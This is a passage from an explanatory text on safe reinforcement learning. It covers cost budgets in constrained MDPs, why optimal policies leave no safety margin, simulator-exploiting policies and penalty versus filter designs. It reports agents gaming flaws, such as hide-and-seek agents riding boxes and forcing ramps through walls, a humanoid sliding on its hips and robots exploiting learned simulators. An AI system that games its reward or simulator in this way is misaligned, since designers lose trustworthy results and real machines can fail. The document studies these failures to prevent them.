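The reward for the EAST plasma gave points for unused coil current, but much of the research on safe reinforcement learning keeps safety out of the reward. The agent receives a separate score, called the cost, and the designer sets a budget that the average cost must not exceed. In a large class of these problems, the best policy's average cost equals the budget, which leaves no margin. Researchers disagree on whether that is a fault.

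### Reward and cost as separate totals

The standard form of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with a safety constraint attached. At each step the agent receives a reward and a cost, and the cost is zero if nothing unsafe happens. Write J_r(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π and J_c(π) for its expected total cost, both discounted. The agent's task is to

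maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost budget.

Suppose the small interception aircraft incurred a cost of 1 for every step above its critical angle of attack, and the limit d were 25. At 50 steps a second, and if we ignore the discount, it could spend an average of half a second per episode in a stall. A policy with a cost of 24 would be just as acceptable as one with a cost of zero.

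Many algorithms solve the problem with a Lagrange multiplier λ, an adjustable penalty weight. The agent maximises J_r − λ(J_c − d). The algorithm raises λ while the cost is over budget and lowers it, but never below zero, while the cost is under budget. The designer still has to choose d, but no longer has to guess a weight like the ones in the F-16 reward.

### Why nothing is left over

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the result about full spending as a theorem, though they describe the underlying property as well known. It applies to problems with finitely many states and actions, and to policies that choose an action, possibly at random, from the current state alone. It has two further conditions:

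- At least one policy meets the budget.
- Every policy that maximises reward without regard to cost exceeds the budget.

Under these conditions, every best policy within the budget has a cost of exactly d.

The proof uses visit frequencies, meaning how often a policy takes each action in each state. A policy's total reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of each frequency times its reward, and its total cost is the same sum with costs in place of rewards. If we average the frequencies of two policies, some third policy has exactly those frequencies, so its total reward and total cost are the same averages of the original policies' totals.

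Suppose a safe policy has a reward of 5 and a cost of 10, a fast policy has a reward of 9 and a cost of 50, and the cost budget is 25.

| Share of the fast policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 5.8 | 18 |
| 0.375 | 6.5 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 30 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 50 |

The safe policy isn't the best one within the budget, because mixing in a little of the fast policy earns more and still costs less than 25. The same argument rules out any other policy that costs less than d. The mixture with a share of 0.375 is the best blend of these two policies, although some unrelated policy might earn more at the same cost.

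One way to produce this mixture is to pick a policy at random before each episode, with a 37.5% chance of picking the fast one. If each policy's cost varies little between episodes, more than a third of the episodes then cost about 50, twice the budget. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, object to CMDPs because an optimal solution may combine rare catastrophic behaviour with frequent behaviour that is too cautious.

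The theorem doesn't apply if the policy with the highest reward already meets the budget. This was probably true of the jet trainer in a steep climb, because its fastest recovery also avoided negative g. The theorem also assumes that the designer can mix policies. If the designer could use only the safe policy or the fast one, the safe one would be the best choice and 15 units of the budget would go unused. A neural network may not be able to represent every policy, and Fan and colleagues note that the result holds for a network only if it can match the best policy overall.

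### An algorithm that raises cost on purpose

Fan and colleagues built an algorithm that steers towards the budget from both sides. Let g_r be the direction in which a change to the policy's parameters raises reward fastest, and g_c the direction that raises cost fastest. Let δ = J_c − d, which is negative when the policy is under budget. Each update adds two components:

- **Reward at constant cost.** This is g_r − (g_r·g_c/|g_c|²)·g_c, the part of the reward direction that leaves cost unchanged for a small step.
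- **Movement towards the budget.** This is −ηδ·g_c/(|g_c| + ε), where η sets the strength and ε again prevents division by zero.

Suppose the policy has two parameters, with g_r = (2, 1), g_c = (1, 0) and η = 0.1. The first component is (0, 1). If the policy's cost is 40 and the budget is 25, the second component is (−1.5, 0), which lowers the cost. If the policy's cost is 10, the second component is (+1.5, 0), which raises the cost by design.

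Raising the cost is useful because using spare budget can often increase the reward. Fan and colleagues prove that if the direction that increases reward partly aligns with the direction that increases cost, a small enough step that uses some of the spare budget increases the reward. In the mixing example, each extra unit of cost adds 0.1 points of reward, so using the safe policy's 15 spare units would add 1.5 points.

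However, the second component pushes the cost up whether or not the reward rises with it. Suppose the highest-reward policy costs 10 and the budget d is 25. A Lagrangian method can lower its multiplier to zero and follow the reward to the policy that costs 10. The boundary-seeking update would keep raising the cost to 25 and could lose reward as a result. This follows from the equations, but Fan and colleagues report no such run. Their proof that the cost converges to d assumes exact gradients, suitably shrinking steps and a cost gradient that never vanishes, but it doesn't assume that the budget restricts the best policy. A designer could check whether it does by first training an agent with no constraint and seeing whether its cost exceeds d.

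The version that Fan and colleagues ran also has to estimate δ. It predicts future cost with a neural network and corrects the prediction with costs from the latest batch of episodes. They call this estimate a heuristic, and their convergence proofs don't cover it.

### Results on a navigation task

The experiment uses one task, SafetyPointGoal1-v0 from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard collection of test tasks. A simulated robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Fan and colleagues compared their algorithm with CRPO and ESPO. CRPO switches between improving reward and reducing cost, depending on whether the policy meets the budget. ESPO combines the reward and cost gradients according to how they interact.

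The boundary-seeking algorithm earned the most reward and kept its cost near the limit, while both baselines settled well below the limit. The paper shows this only as training curves. It doesn't state the final rewards and costs, the value of d or the number of training runs, so it's hard to judge how large or reliable the advantage is. Fan and colleagues caution that the result doesn't establish a general ranking.

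They also score each algorithm on the distance between its cost and the budget d, where smaller is better. With a budget of 25, a policy that costs 30 gets the same score as one that costs 20, although only the first breaks the constraint.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give figures for five other algorithms on the same navigation task, PointGoal1, with 1,000 steps per episode and a budget of 25. They ran 100 test episodes for each trained policy and averaged the results over three or four training runs.

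| Algorithm | Reward | Mean cost | Mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Four of the five methods incurred about twice their budgeted cost. Fan and colleagues say that standard methods often settle below the limit, as their two baselines did, but exceeding it seems to be at least as common a problem on this task. Distance from the budget is a poor guide to performance. CPO came closest to the budget of 25 but earned the least reward, and PPO-Lagrangian incurred more cost than SAC-Lagrangian while earning less than half the reward.

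The theorem concerns discounted cost, but Tetteh and Fleming report undiscounted totals, as is usual for these tasks. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than 1% of one at the start. A policy whose violations mostly come late could therefore meet a discounted budget exactly and still have a much higher total cost.

### Limits on averages and limits at every moment

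A budget on average cost doesn't restrict how the cost is spread across episodes. In an example from Tetteh and Fleming, a policy has no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25. If each stalled step adds 1 to the cost and there are 50 steps a second, one flight in ten includes two seconds of stall.

Wachi and colleagues list seven ways to write a safety constraint. The table applies to this policy three of them, plus a chance limit with a threshold of 5% and the worst-episode measure used by Tetteh and Fleming.

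| Type of limit | Requirement | Result for the example policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean cost per episode at most 25 | Passes, at 10 |
| Worst episodes | Mean cost of the worst 10% at most 25 | Fails, at 100 |
| Chance | Any unsafe step in at most 5% of episodes | Fails, at 10% |
| Every episode | Cost at most 25 in every episode | Fails |
| Every moment | No unsafe step at any time | Fails |

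The right type of constraint depends on the harm. *FISAR* (2020) supports a total budget when some violation over an episode is tolerable, because the designer can't divide that allowance among individual moments in advance. A total budget might suit wear on a motor, but it doesn't suit a load factor that could kill the pilot in a single moment beyond the limit.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires measured the difference on CarGoal1, a similar navigation task with a simulated car. They trained one policy with an average limit and another with a penalty only on the part of an episode's cost above the budget. With the budget at 25, the policy with the average limit earned 34.0 points at a mean cost of 24.4 and exceeded the budget in 36.4% of episodes. The other earned 33.3 points at a mean cost of 11.0 and exceeded the budget in 9.4%. The average limit therefore led to only 2% more reward, with a mean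 cost 13 units higher. Caution reduced the reward more when they trained separate policies for one fixed budget. The stricter penalty then cut violations from 32.6% of episodes to 0.7%, but it also reduced the reward by 18%.

A limit that must hold at every moment can still be expressed in a CMDP. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2023) gives a conversion in which the cost at each step equals any excess over the limit and the budget is zero. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a budget above zero is incompatible with such a hard limit because it permits some violation.

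The boundary theorem is no longer useful when the budget is zero, because every permitted policy has a cost of zero and so uses the whole budget. The physical margin can still disappear, because the cost is zero at every angle below the limit, just as all those angles were equivalent under the 15-degree cutoff.

Something like this may happen in HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated robot earns reward for running forwards and incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. One algorithm Tetteh and Fleming tested earned about 2,900 points with a mean cost of zero. The robot probably ran close to the speed limit, though they don't report its speed. A designer who wants a reserve in such a task has to make the cost begin at a lower speed, because a smaller d won't provide one.

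When the budget is above zero, an all-or-nothing cost also gives the agent no reason to keep a violation small, because a step at 15.1 degrees incurs the same cost as a step at 40. A cost that grows with the size of the violation would give it a reason.

### Whether unused budget is waste

Fan and colleagues treat unused budget as a missed opportunity. If d is the acceptable amount of unsafe behaviour, a policy that stays well below it may give up reward without meeting any further requirement the designer set. A reserve left by an imperfect algorithm is also unreliable, because its size is unrelated to the errors it would need to cover. A designer who wants to keep five units in reserve below a limit of 25 can set d to 20 and have the algorithm aim for that. The tokamak researchers did much the same when they built their whole reserve into the threshold k.

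This argument assumes that d already allows for errors in the simulator and the cost estimates, and that the designer doesn't mind cost below d. Suppose instead that each unit of cost does harm worth h points of reward. The safe policy is then worth 5 − 10h and the mixture 6.5 − 25h, so the designer prefers the safe policy if h is greater than 0.1. In that case, an agent that spends the whole budget has solved the problem as posed but is reward hacking in the broad sense.

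Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat reward as a flexible target and the cost limit as a rigid boundary. In a simplified driving task, they reward speed and penalise speeds above 10. A policy trained only on recordings at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and often broke the limit, while one trained on a wider range of safe driving was smooth and kept a margin. Their policies learn from a fixed set of recordings, which may contain little driving near the limit. The result may therefore not apply to an agent that can generate its own experience there, though such an agent still depends on the simulator being accurate.

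Training can also underestimate cost. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared the cost estimates of two standard algorithms with the true costs, averaged over 1,000 episodes, and found the estimates consistently too low. The cause is a selection effect. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. An algorithm that picks the lower estimate will get 8 three times out of four, so its chosen estimates average 9. The batch correction used by Fan and colleagues would cancel an error that is the same in every state, but it might not cancel one that is larger in dangerous states.

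The sim-to-real gap can add to this error. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, prove an upper bound on the real cost:

real cost ≤ simulated cost + (γL/(1 − γ)) × average model error.

The model error is the distance between the simulator's prediction of the next state and the real one, and L is the most that future cost can change per unit of distance between states. With γ = 0.99, L = 1 and an average error of 0.05, the extra term is about 5. A policy that costs 25 in simulation could then cost up to 30 in reality, while one that costs 20 in simulation would stay within the budget. The real cost may also be lower than the simulated cost, but even if errors in both directions are equally likely, a policy trained to cost exactly d in simulation will exceed d in reality about half the time. Domain randomisation also often fails to keep policies within their constraints in practice, according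 to As and colleagues.

People who treat the budget as a ceiling therefore assume that d is the true limit, with no allowance for error subtracted, while people who want to spend it all assume the allowance has already been subtracted. The two positions are compatible if the designer writes down the allowance. If the real limit is 25 and the error could be as large as 5, the agent should aim for at most 20, and between 10 and 20 the only question is whether the extra reward is worth the extra harm.

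The budgets in published experiments seldom come from such a calculation. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the threshold as a manual choice that often needs much tuning. *ROSARL* (2023) uses a budget of 25 on this family of navigation tasks because an earlier benchmark paper did. Nobody derived that number from the harm of entering a hazard, so experiments on these tasks can show whether an algorithm hits its budget but not whether hitting it is desirable.

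Moghimi and Ávila Pires offer a practical way to choose the budget. Their policy takes the budget as an input, so a designer can train it once, try several budgets and see how much reward each increase adds. On most of their six speed-limit tasks, the budget made little difference to the reward, so a designer could set it near zero.

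## Policies that exploit errors in the simulator

The selection effect that makes cost estimates too low also applies to whole policies. Training tries many policies in the simulator and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the policy's true value plus an error, so a policy can score highest because it is good or because the simulator overestimates it. The selected policy is therefore more likely than the others to have a large error in its favour, even if the simulator is right on average.

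### How selection favours overestimated policies

Suppose ten policies are equally good, and the simulator's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The score of any policy chosen in advance is right on average, but the highest of the ten scores is about 1.5 too high. The overestimate grows with the number of policies:

| Policies compared | Average overestimate of the winner |
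|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

A learning algorithm changes its policy in small steps, so the errors of successive policies are not independent and the table doesn't predict the overestimate in a real training run. The direction of the effect is general, though. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call it the simulation optimisation bias and prove that

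average of (best simulated score) − best true value ≥ 0,

even when the errors in the simulator's parameters average out to zero. Other fields know the same effect under other names. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) credits the term "Optimizer's Curse" to Smith and Winkler, who described it in 2006. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that it can occur even if the model is highly accurate on its training data.

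With ten equally good policies, the overestimate is disappointing but harmless, because no other choice would have been better. It does harm when the simulator is less accurate for some policies than for others. Suppose a cautious policy is worth 1 point and the simulator scores it exactly. Nine bolder policies that operate near the limit are worth 0, and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that at least one of the nine scores above 1 is 1 − 0.841⁹, or about 79%. Training then picks a policy 1 point worse than the cautious one, even though the simulator's scores are unbiased for all ten.

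Averaging over several simulators reduces the problem. If each policy's score is the mean from 25 simulators with independent errors, the standard deviation falls to 0.2 and a bold policy almost never wins. This is one explanation for why domain randomisation helps. Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias can only shrink, on average, as more simulators are sampled. Their algorithm compares a candidate policy with the best policy for a sampled set of simulators, and uses the difference to decide when to stop training. The policies it trained for a ball-balancing plate and a pole on a cart worked on the real devices without further training.

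Averaging across simulators removes only the errors that differ between them, so it cannot correct an error they all share, such as omitting the small aircraft's stall.

### Why errors are often largest near a limit

Pilots and operators normally keep a machine well inside its limits, so recordings of ordinary operation contain little data from near those limits. Collecting more is expensive and can damage the machine, though a wind tunnel can supply some of it safely, as it did for the F-16 model. Physical behaviour also tends to change abruptly at a limit, as when a wing stalls or a foot slips, so a formula fitted to safe operation may extrapolate badly. But at some limits, such as an arbitrary speed limit for a robot, the physics is much the same on either side.

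Policies are especially likely to exploit errors in learned simulators, which are neural networks fitted to recordings. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) notes that these simulators are uncertain where data are scarce, and that a policy trained only inside one has no real-world trial and error to correct the mistakes.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes an extreme case. The researchers rebuilt several versions of a learned simulator of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, from 10,000 rows of recorded data that included no falls. These versions were accurate on recordings held back for testing. Policies trained in the versions built from a single network fell in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes there, but in all 80 test episodes outside the learned simulators.

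The policies' states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recordings as those of the original developers' policy. When the researchers gave the simulators the true history of the robot's motion, they still predicted a real fall within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. Yet a version with five prediction heads, trained on the same recordings, predicted a fall in every simulated episode by about step 17. The recordings evidently did not determine whether the robot would fall in those states, so the prediction depended on how the researchers built the network.

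### A gap in a wall, with wind

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose training the simulator to resist exploitation. Researchers usually train a learned simulator to minimise its average prediction error on the data. Dann and colleagues want the simulator that minimises

the maximum over all policies π of |J_real(π) − J_sim(π)|,

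where J_real(π) and J_sim(π) are the policy's values in the real system and in the simulator. A simulator that does well on this measure has no policy whose score is badly wrong.

They illustrate the method with an agent that moves in a square with sides of length 1. The agent starts near the left edge at half height and has to get past x = 0.9 on the right. A wall at x = 0.5 blocks the way except for a gap 0.1 high in the middle. The agent can move up to 0.1 in each direction per step. A wind pushes it down by 0.05 per step in front of the gap and inside it.

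The first data come from random actions, with starting points spread evenly over the square. Few of these samples fall in the gap, so the first simulator predicts the wind badly. Dann and colleagues expect it to learn that the agent can move freely everywhere. In that simulator, the best route would be a straight line to the right. In the true environment, one step of wind would push an agent on that line down to the gap's lower edge, and a second would leave it facing the wall. A policy that allowed for the wind would steer upwards by 0.05 to cancel it.

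This fault barely changes the average error. If the windy patch covers 1% of the square, an error of 0.05 there adds only 0.0005 to the average. But every successful route must cross the patch. The trip takes about eight steps at full speed, so a policy that spends even one of them in the wind encounters the error about 12 times as often as it occurs in the data. Dann and colleagues' bound on the simulator's error for any policy grows in proportion to the largest such ratio.

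A second network, the critic, learns to estimate the simulator's error. It receives a state, an action and a next state, and is trained to give real next states higher scores than simulated ones. A constraint keeps the scores of two next states from differing by more than the distance between them, so the difference in scores estimates how far the prediction is from reality. When an agent in the wind moves straight right, the simulator's prediction is 0.05 too high, so the difference in scores should be about 0.05. Where the simulator is right, the difference should be close to zero.

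The method then repeats three steps:

1. Update the critic on the latest real data.
2. Adjust the simulator so that the critic gives its predictions higher scores, which moves them closer to the real next states.
3. Collect new real data, mostly where the critic finds the largest errors.

The critic found large errors along the wall and in the windy passage. The first rounds of new data concentrated on the wind in front of the gap, and the final simulator correctly predicted the downward push inside it. Dann and colleagues show these results as maps and don't report numerical error values. They also didn't train a policy to exploit the first simulator, so the experiment demonstrates finding and correcting simulator errors, but not a policy exploiting them.

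### Results on control tasks

Dann and colleagues tested the same approach on five simulated control tasks. To imitate a policy that avoids difficult states, they used training data that under-represented the states where the dynamics are hardest to predict, such as foot contacts and joint limits. The test data covered all states evenly. The table gives the root-mean-square prediction error of a standard simulator and of one trained with the critic, averaged over five runs.

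| Task | Hard states, standard | Hard states, critic | All states, standard | All states, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.178 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 0.076 |
| Reacher | 0.154 | 0.100 | 0.108 | 0.080 |
| Hopper | 0.140 | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.068 |
| Swimmer | 0.383 | 0.205 | 0.282 | 0.184 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.235 | 0.135 | 0.232 | 0.134 |

The error in the hard states fell by between 35% and 54%. On Pendulum, the average error rose by more than a third. Dann and colleagues attribute this rise to a tradeoff in which the simulator became less accurate in easy states and more accurate in hard ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile if policies visit the hard states.

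However, the standard simulator learned only from the initial biased data, while the other also received new samples from the hard states. Some of the improvement may come from the extra samples alone. A baseline with the same number of randomly chosen new samples would show how much the critic adds. Giving the hard states too much weight can also increase the error in them. In a separate test on Hopper, that error was 0.077 when a new sample could count at most three times as much as an ordinary one, and 0.119 when the cap was ten times.

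Another experiment compares the methods more fairly, because both collected a million steps of data. The baseline collected its data with an agent that pursued the task reward. In Dann and colleagues' method, half of the agent's reward came from the task and half from the errors the critic found. The task reward kept the agent from wasting samples on irrelevant errors, such as errors in simulating a robot thrashing after it has fallen. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside each finished simulator and tested them in the original environment.

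Policies trained in the critic-guided simulator came close to the best possible return on all four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, controlling a pendulum and reaching with an arm. Policies trained in the baseline simulator failed on every task except balancing the pole. The critic-guided method fitted its final simulator in the standard way, so the method's advantage probably came from the choice of data. The "real" environment in these tests was a physics simulator, so the tests did not measure how well the method works on hardware.

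The method needs real data from the places where the simulator is wrong. For an aircraft, that could mean flying close to the stall many times. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that in some applications, data can't be chosen freely. The tokamak researchers avoided needing such data by keeping their policy out of regions their simulator represented poorly.

*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) applies the data-collecting approach to a humanoid robot, a Unitree G1 that had to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. The policy exploited a flaw in the learned simulator that let it pull the box towards the hand by an "invisible force", without touching it. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot, recorded what happened, and retrained the simulator on the recordings. They report that this removed the flaw. The policy's behaviour had shown them where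 the simulator was wrong, and the real test carried little risk because a failed attempt only leaves the box where it is. Testing a policy that exploits a simulator's failure to model stall would be much more dangerous.

### Hide-and-seek and a humanoid that slid

Dharna and colleagues collect further examples from researchers' accounts. In one, OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks, ramps and walls. The hiders earned reward for staying hidden and the seekers for finding them. The designers assumed the game would stay in one place, but the early version had no boundary. The hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run backwards with it indefinitely, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers fixed this by enclosing the play area and penalizing agents according to how far they went outside it.

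The agents then found errors in the simulated physics. An agent could propel itself whether or not it was standing on the ground, so seekers climbed onto a box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. Hiders learned to force a ramp through the wall, out of the seekers' reach, by pushing it into a corner at just the right angle. Dharna and colleagues don't describe a repair for either exploit. Letting agents propel themselves only when they touch the ground would presumably stop the box-riding, but preventing the ramp exploit would require more accurate contact forces or a rule against moving objects out of the area.

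In another example, Batra and colleagues removed the rule that ends a simulated humanoid's episode when its torso drops too low. Their algorithm rewarded new ways of moving, which it sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They had assumed that a value near zero for both feet was impossible. But the humanoid fell over at once and pushed itself forward with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, and its feet hardly touched the ground. Dharna and colleagues give no fix, and the experiment didn't need one because it was meant to find unusual gaits. A designer who wants walking could prevent this gait by restoring the height rule, which had made training easier but had also enforced an unstated requirement to stay upright.

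These accounts show that trained agents exploit gaps in a simulator's physics and rules, including gaps that experienced researchers missed, but they don't show how often this happens. Dharna and colleagues chose 26 anecdotes for their surprise, and nobody counted the training runs in which nothing odd happened. The collection therefore can't support their statement that such mischief is "the rule and not the exception". Selecting for surprise could also leave out exploits that are hard to notice. A robot sliding on its hips is obvious on video, but a controller that flies an aircraft two degrees too close to its stall appears to be flying well.

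Comparing predicted with actual returns gives better evidence of how often policies exploit simulator errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) did this on the Acrobot Swingup task, with three training runs and ten test episodes for each, and found only small differences. The researchers suggest that their policy may avoid exploiting the learned model because it predicts only a short way ahead and replans at every step. The ANYmal policies, by contrast, fell in every test episode.

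## Ways to build a limit into training, compared

Better data can correct a simulator's errors, but the designer still has to decide how to build the limit into training. The machines described so far used cutoffs, penalties, cost budgets and filters, but each on a different task, so it is hard to tell which design keeps more margin. A task that contains only the limit makes the comparison easier.

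### Penalty shapes on one task

Suppose an agent chooses an angle of attack m and earns m points per step. The limit is 15 degrees, and crossing it ends the episode, so the agent loses far more points than it could gain from any angle. Unlike the set-point example with gusts, this task has no noise, so the aircraft flies at exactly m. With termination alone, the agent settles just under 15 degrees. We can then add a penalty with a warning threshold of 12 degrees and see how much the agent lowers its angle.

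A linear penalty subtracts w(m − 12). Each degree above 12 earns one point and loses w. If w is greater than 1, the agent stays at 12. If w is less than 1, each extra degree still raises the total, and the agent goes up to 15, as it would without the penalty.

A quadratic penalty subtracts w(m − 12)². Its slope is 2w(m − 12), which is zero at the threshold, so the agent always goes past 12. It stops where the slope reaches 1, at

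m = 12 + 1/(2w),

or 13 degrees for w = 0.5. If w is less than 1/6, the agent reaches the limit.

A logarithmic barrier adds μ ln(15 − m) to the reward. This term falls without bound as m approaches 15, at a rate of μ/(15 − m) per degree, so the agent stops μ degrees below the limit.

A flat penalty subtracts the same P points at every angle above 12. The agent compares 12 points at the threshold with almost 15 − P at the limit. It stays at 12 if P is more than 3, otherwise goes to just under 15, and never settles in between. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a flat penalty that starts at the limit, with a further loss if the episode terminates. In this task, the agent would still settle just under 15 with that penalty, as it does with termination alone.

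The table also shows what happens if each degree earns 2 points instead of 1, as it might in a tighter turn.

| Penalty per step | Set-point at 1 point per degree | Set-point at 2 points per degree |
|---|---|---|
| None (termination only) | just under 15° | just under 15° |
| Flat, 4 points above 12° | 12° | just under 15° |
| Linear from 12°, w = 1.5 | 12° | just under 15° |
| Linear from 12°, w = 0.5 | just under 15° | just under 15° |
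| Quadratic from 12°, w = 0.5 | 13° | 14° |
| Barrier, μ = 1 | 14° | 14.5° |
| Quadratic from 15°, w = 0.5, no termination | 16° | 17° |

A strong enough penalty changes the angle the agent chooses, but the task still rewards a larger one. At 13 degrees with the quadratic penalty, one more degree still earns a point from the task, and the agent stops there only because the penalty grows just as fast. When the task reward doubles, the agent chooses a larger angle. The steep linear penalty keeps the agent at exactly 12 degrees until a degree is worth more than 1.5 points, and then has no effect on the set-point. A designer who knows the most a degree could be worth can choose a slope steeper than that and get a dependable margin. The small aircraft's penalty, which is steepest at its threshold, is closer to this design than the F-16's, which starts out flat.

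The barrier always keeps the agent off the limit in this task, but it grows slowly. With μ = 1, it subtracts only 4.6 points at 14.99 degrees. It is undefined beyond 15 degrees, so the designer needs a separate rule for a gust that carries the aircraft over. It also measures distance to the limit in the formula, which may differ from the angle at which the wing really stalls. If that angle is 13.5 degrees, an agent at 14 has already stalled.

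### Tuning the conditions that end an episode

Termination can also shape behaviour well inside a machine's physical limits. Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*, trained three policies to fly a simulated drone with four rotors to a point and hover there. They wanted a slow policy for inspecting structures, a fast acrobatic one and a baseline in between. An episode ended if the drone flew below 10 cm, strayed more than 3 m from its target, or exceeded thresholds that differed between the policies:

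| Policy | Speed | Rotation rate | Roll and pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobatic | 1.0 | 530 | no separate threshold |
| Baseline | 0.8 | 530 | no separate threshold |
| Inspection | 0.2 | 115 | 15° |

Strict thresholds slowed learning. The inspection policy needed about 700,000 of its 6 million training steps to learn to survive. Lagos Suarez and colleagues then ran 100 test trials of 10 seconds each from random starting points. They report that all three policies settled as fast as intended, with a final error within 2% of the target, and that at least three quarters of the trials had no overshoot in position.

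The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the thresholds, because the researchers also changed the reward. The inspection policy, for example, earned more for flying slowly. The researchers don't report how close the policies came to the thresholds, or give a unit for speed. If the unit is metres per second, a drone at 0.2 can cover at most 2 m in a trial, but about 28% of the random starting points are farther than that from the target. Either the unit is different or the inspection policy flew faster in the tests than its training had allowed. About 5% of the starting points are below the 10 cm floor, so the tests apparently didn't apply the training cutoffs, which makes the second explanation possible. The researchers leave tests on a real drone for future work.

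### An early comparison of a penalty and a filter

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, compared a penalty from a warning threshold with a safety filter. They had machines such as data-centre cooling systems in mind, where an agent must not break a limit even while it is learning. They built four simulated tasks:

- In two Ball tasks, the agent sets the velocity of a ball, on a line or in a cube with sides of length 1. It earns up to one point per step for staying close to a target that jumps to a new place every 2 seconds.
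- In two Spaceship tasks, the agent controls a ship's thrust in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. It earns 1,000 points for reaching a fixed target and nothing before that.

Leaving the box or touching a wall ends the episode. The agents learned with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions.

Dalal and colleagues tested a penalty by setting the reward to −1 in the Ball tasks and −1,000 in the Spaceship tasks whenever the agent was within a distance M of a wall. They tried six values of M from 0.08 to 0.23, with ten training runs for each. At every value, a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation. The best M differed between tasks, and a wider penalty zone was not consistently safer.

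For the filter, they first trained a small neural network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. It predicts how an action will change the limited quantity one step later:

c′ ≈ c + g·a.

Here c is the current value, c′ the next value, a the action, and g the network's estimate of how strongly each part of the action affects c in the current state. The filter then finds the action closest to the policy's proposal p that keeps the prediction at or below a limit C:

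λ = max(0, (c + g·p − C)/(g·g)), a = p − λg.

If the prediction is already within the limit, λ is zero and the proposal passes through unchanged.

Suppose the angle of attack is 14 degrees, the filter's limit is 14.5 degrees, and each unit of elevator command adds 0.5 degrees. The policy outputs a command of 3 units, which would take the angle to 15.5 degrees. Then λ = (14 + 1.5 − 14.5)/0.25 = 4, and the corrected command is 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1 unit, which gives a predicted angle of 14.5 degrees.

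Dalal and colleagues compared the filter with the best penalty for each task and with no protection:

| Task | No protection | Best penalty | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball on a line | Reasonable return, most violations | Better return, fewer violations | Highest return, no violations |
| Ball in a cube | Reasonable return only in the better runs, most violations | Better return, fewer violations | Highest return, no violations |
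| Both Spaceship tasks | No reasonable policy, many violations | Highly negative return, many violations | High return, learned fast, no violations |

The filter prevented every violation in all 40 runs. It also sped up learning, because episodes no longer ended at the walls before the agent had found the target.

The penalty did poorly on the Spaceship tasks, which surprised the researchers. The size of the penalty may explain the result. An agent loses 3,000 points for three steps inside the penalty zone, three times what the target is worth. Once in the zone, it may lose less by hitting the wall and ending the episode than by flying out slowly. The small aircraft's penalty carried a similar risk above the break-even angle.

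These tasks provide little evidence about agents that profit from a thin margin. The ball's targets are always at least 0.2 from a wall, so the reward never favours being right at the edge. The violations probably came from overshooting and random exploration. The filter also had data from 1,000 earlier episodes, some of which ended in violations that the comparison doesn't count. Leaving those violations out is reasonable if a company already has logs from its machine, but less so if it has to collect them.

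### What a filter needs

A filter needs a model that predicts the next step accurately near the limit. In the elevator example, the filter's limit is half a degree below the real one. If a unit of command really adds 0.8 degrees, the corrected command takes the angle to 14.8, which is still safe. The reserve covers the error as long as the true effect is no more than 1 degree per unit, twice the model's estimate. It doesn't cover a wrong value for the critical angle. If ice on the wing lowered the stall angle to 13 degrees, the filter would still keep the aircraft at 14.5 and detect no problem.

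A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well the filter will work. When Dalal and colleagues collected data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the model's predictions became more accurate but the filter performed worse. They concluded that the variety of the data mattered more than the prediction error.

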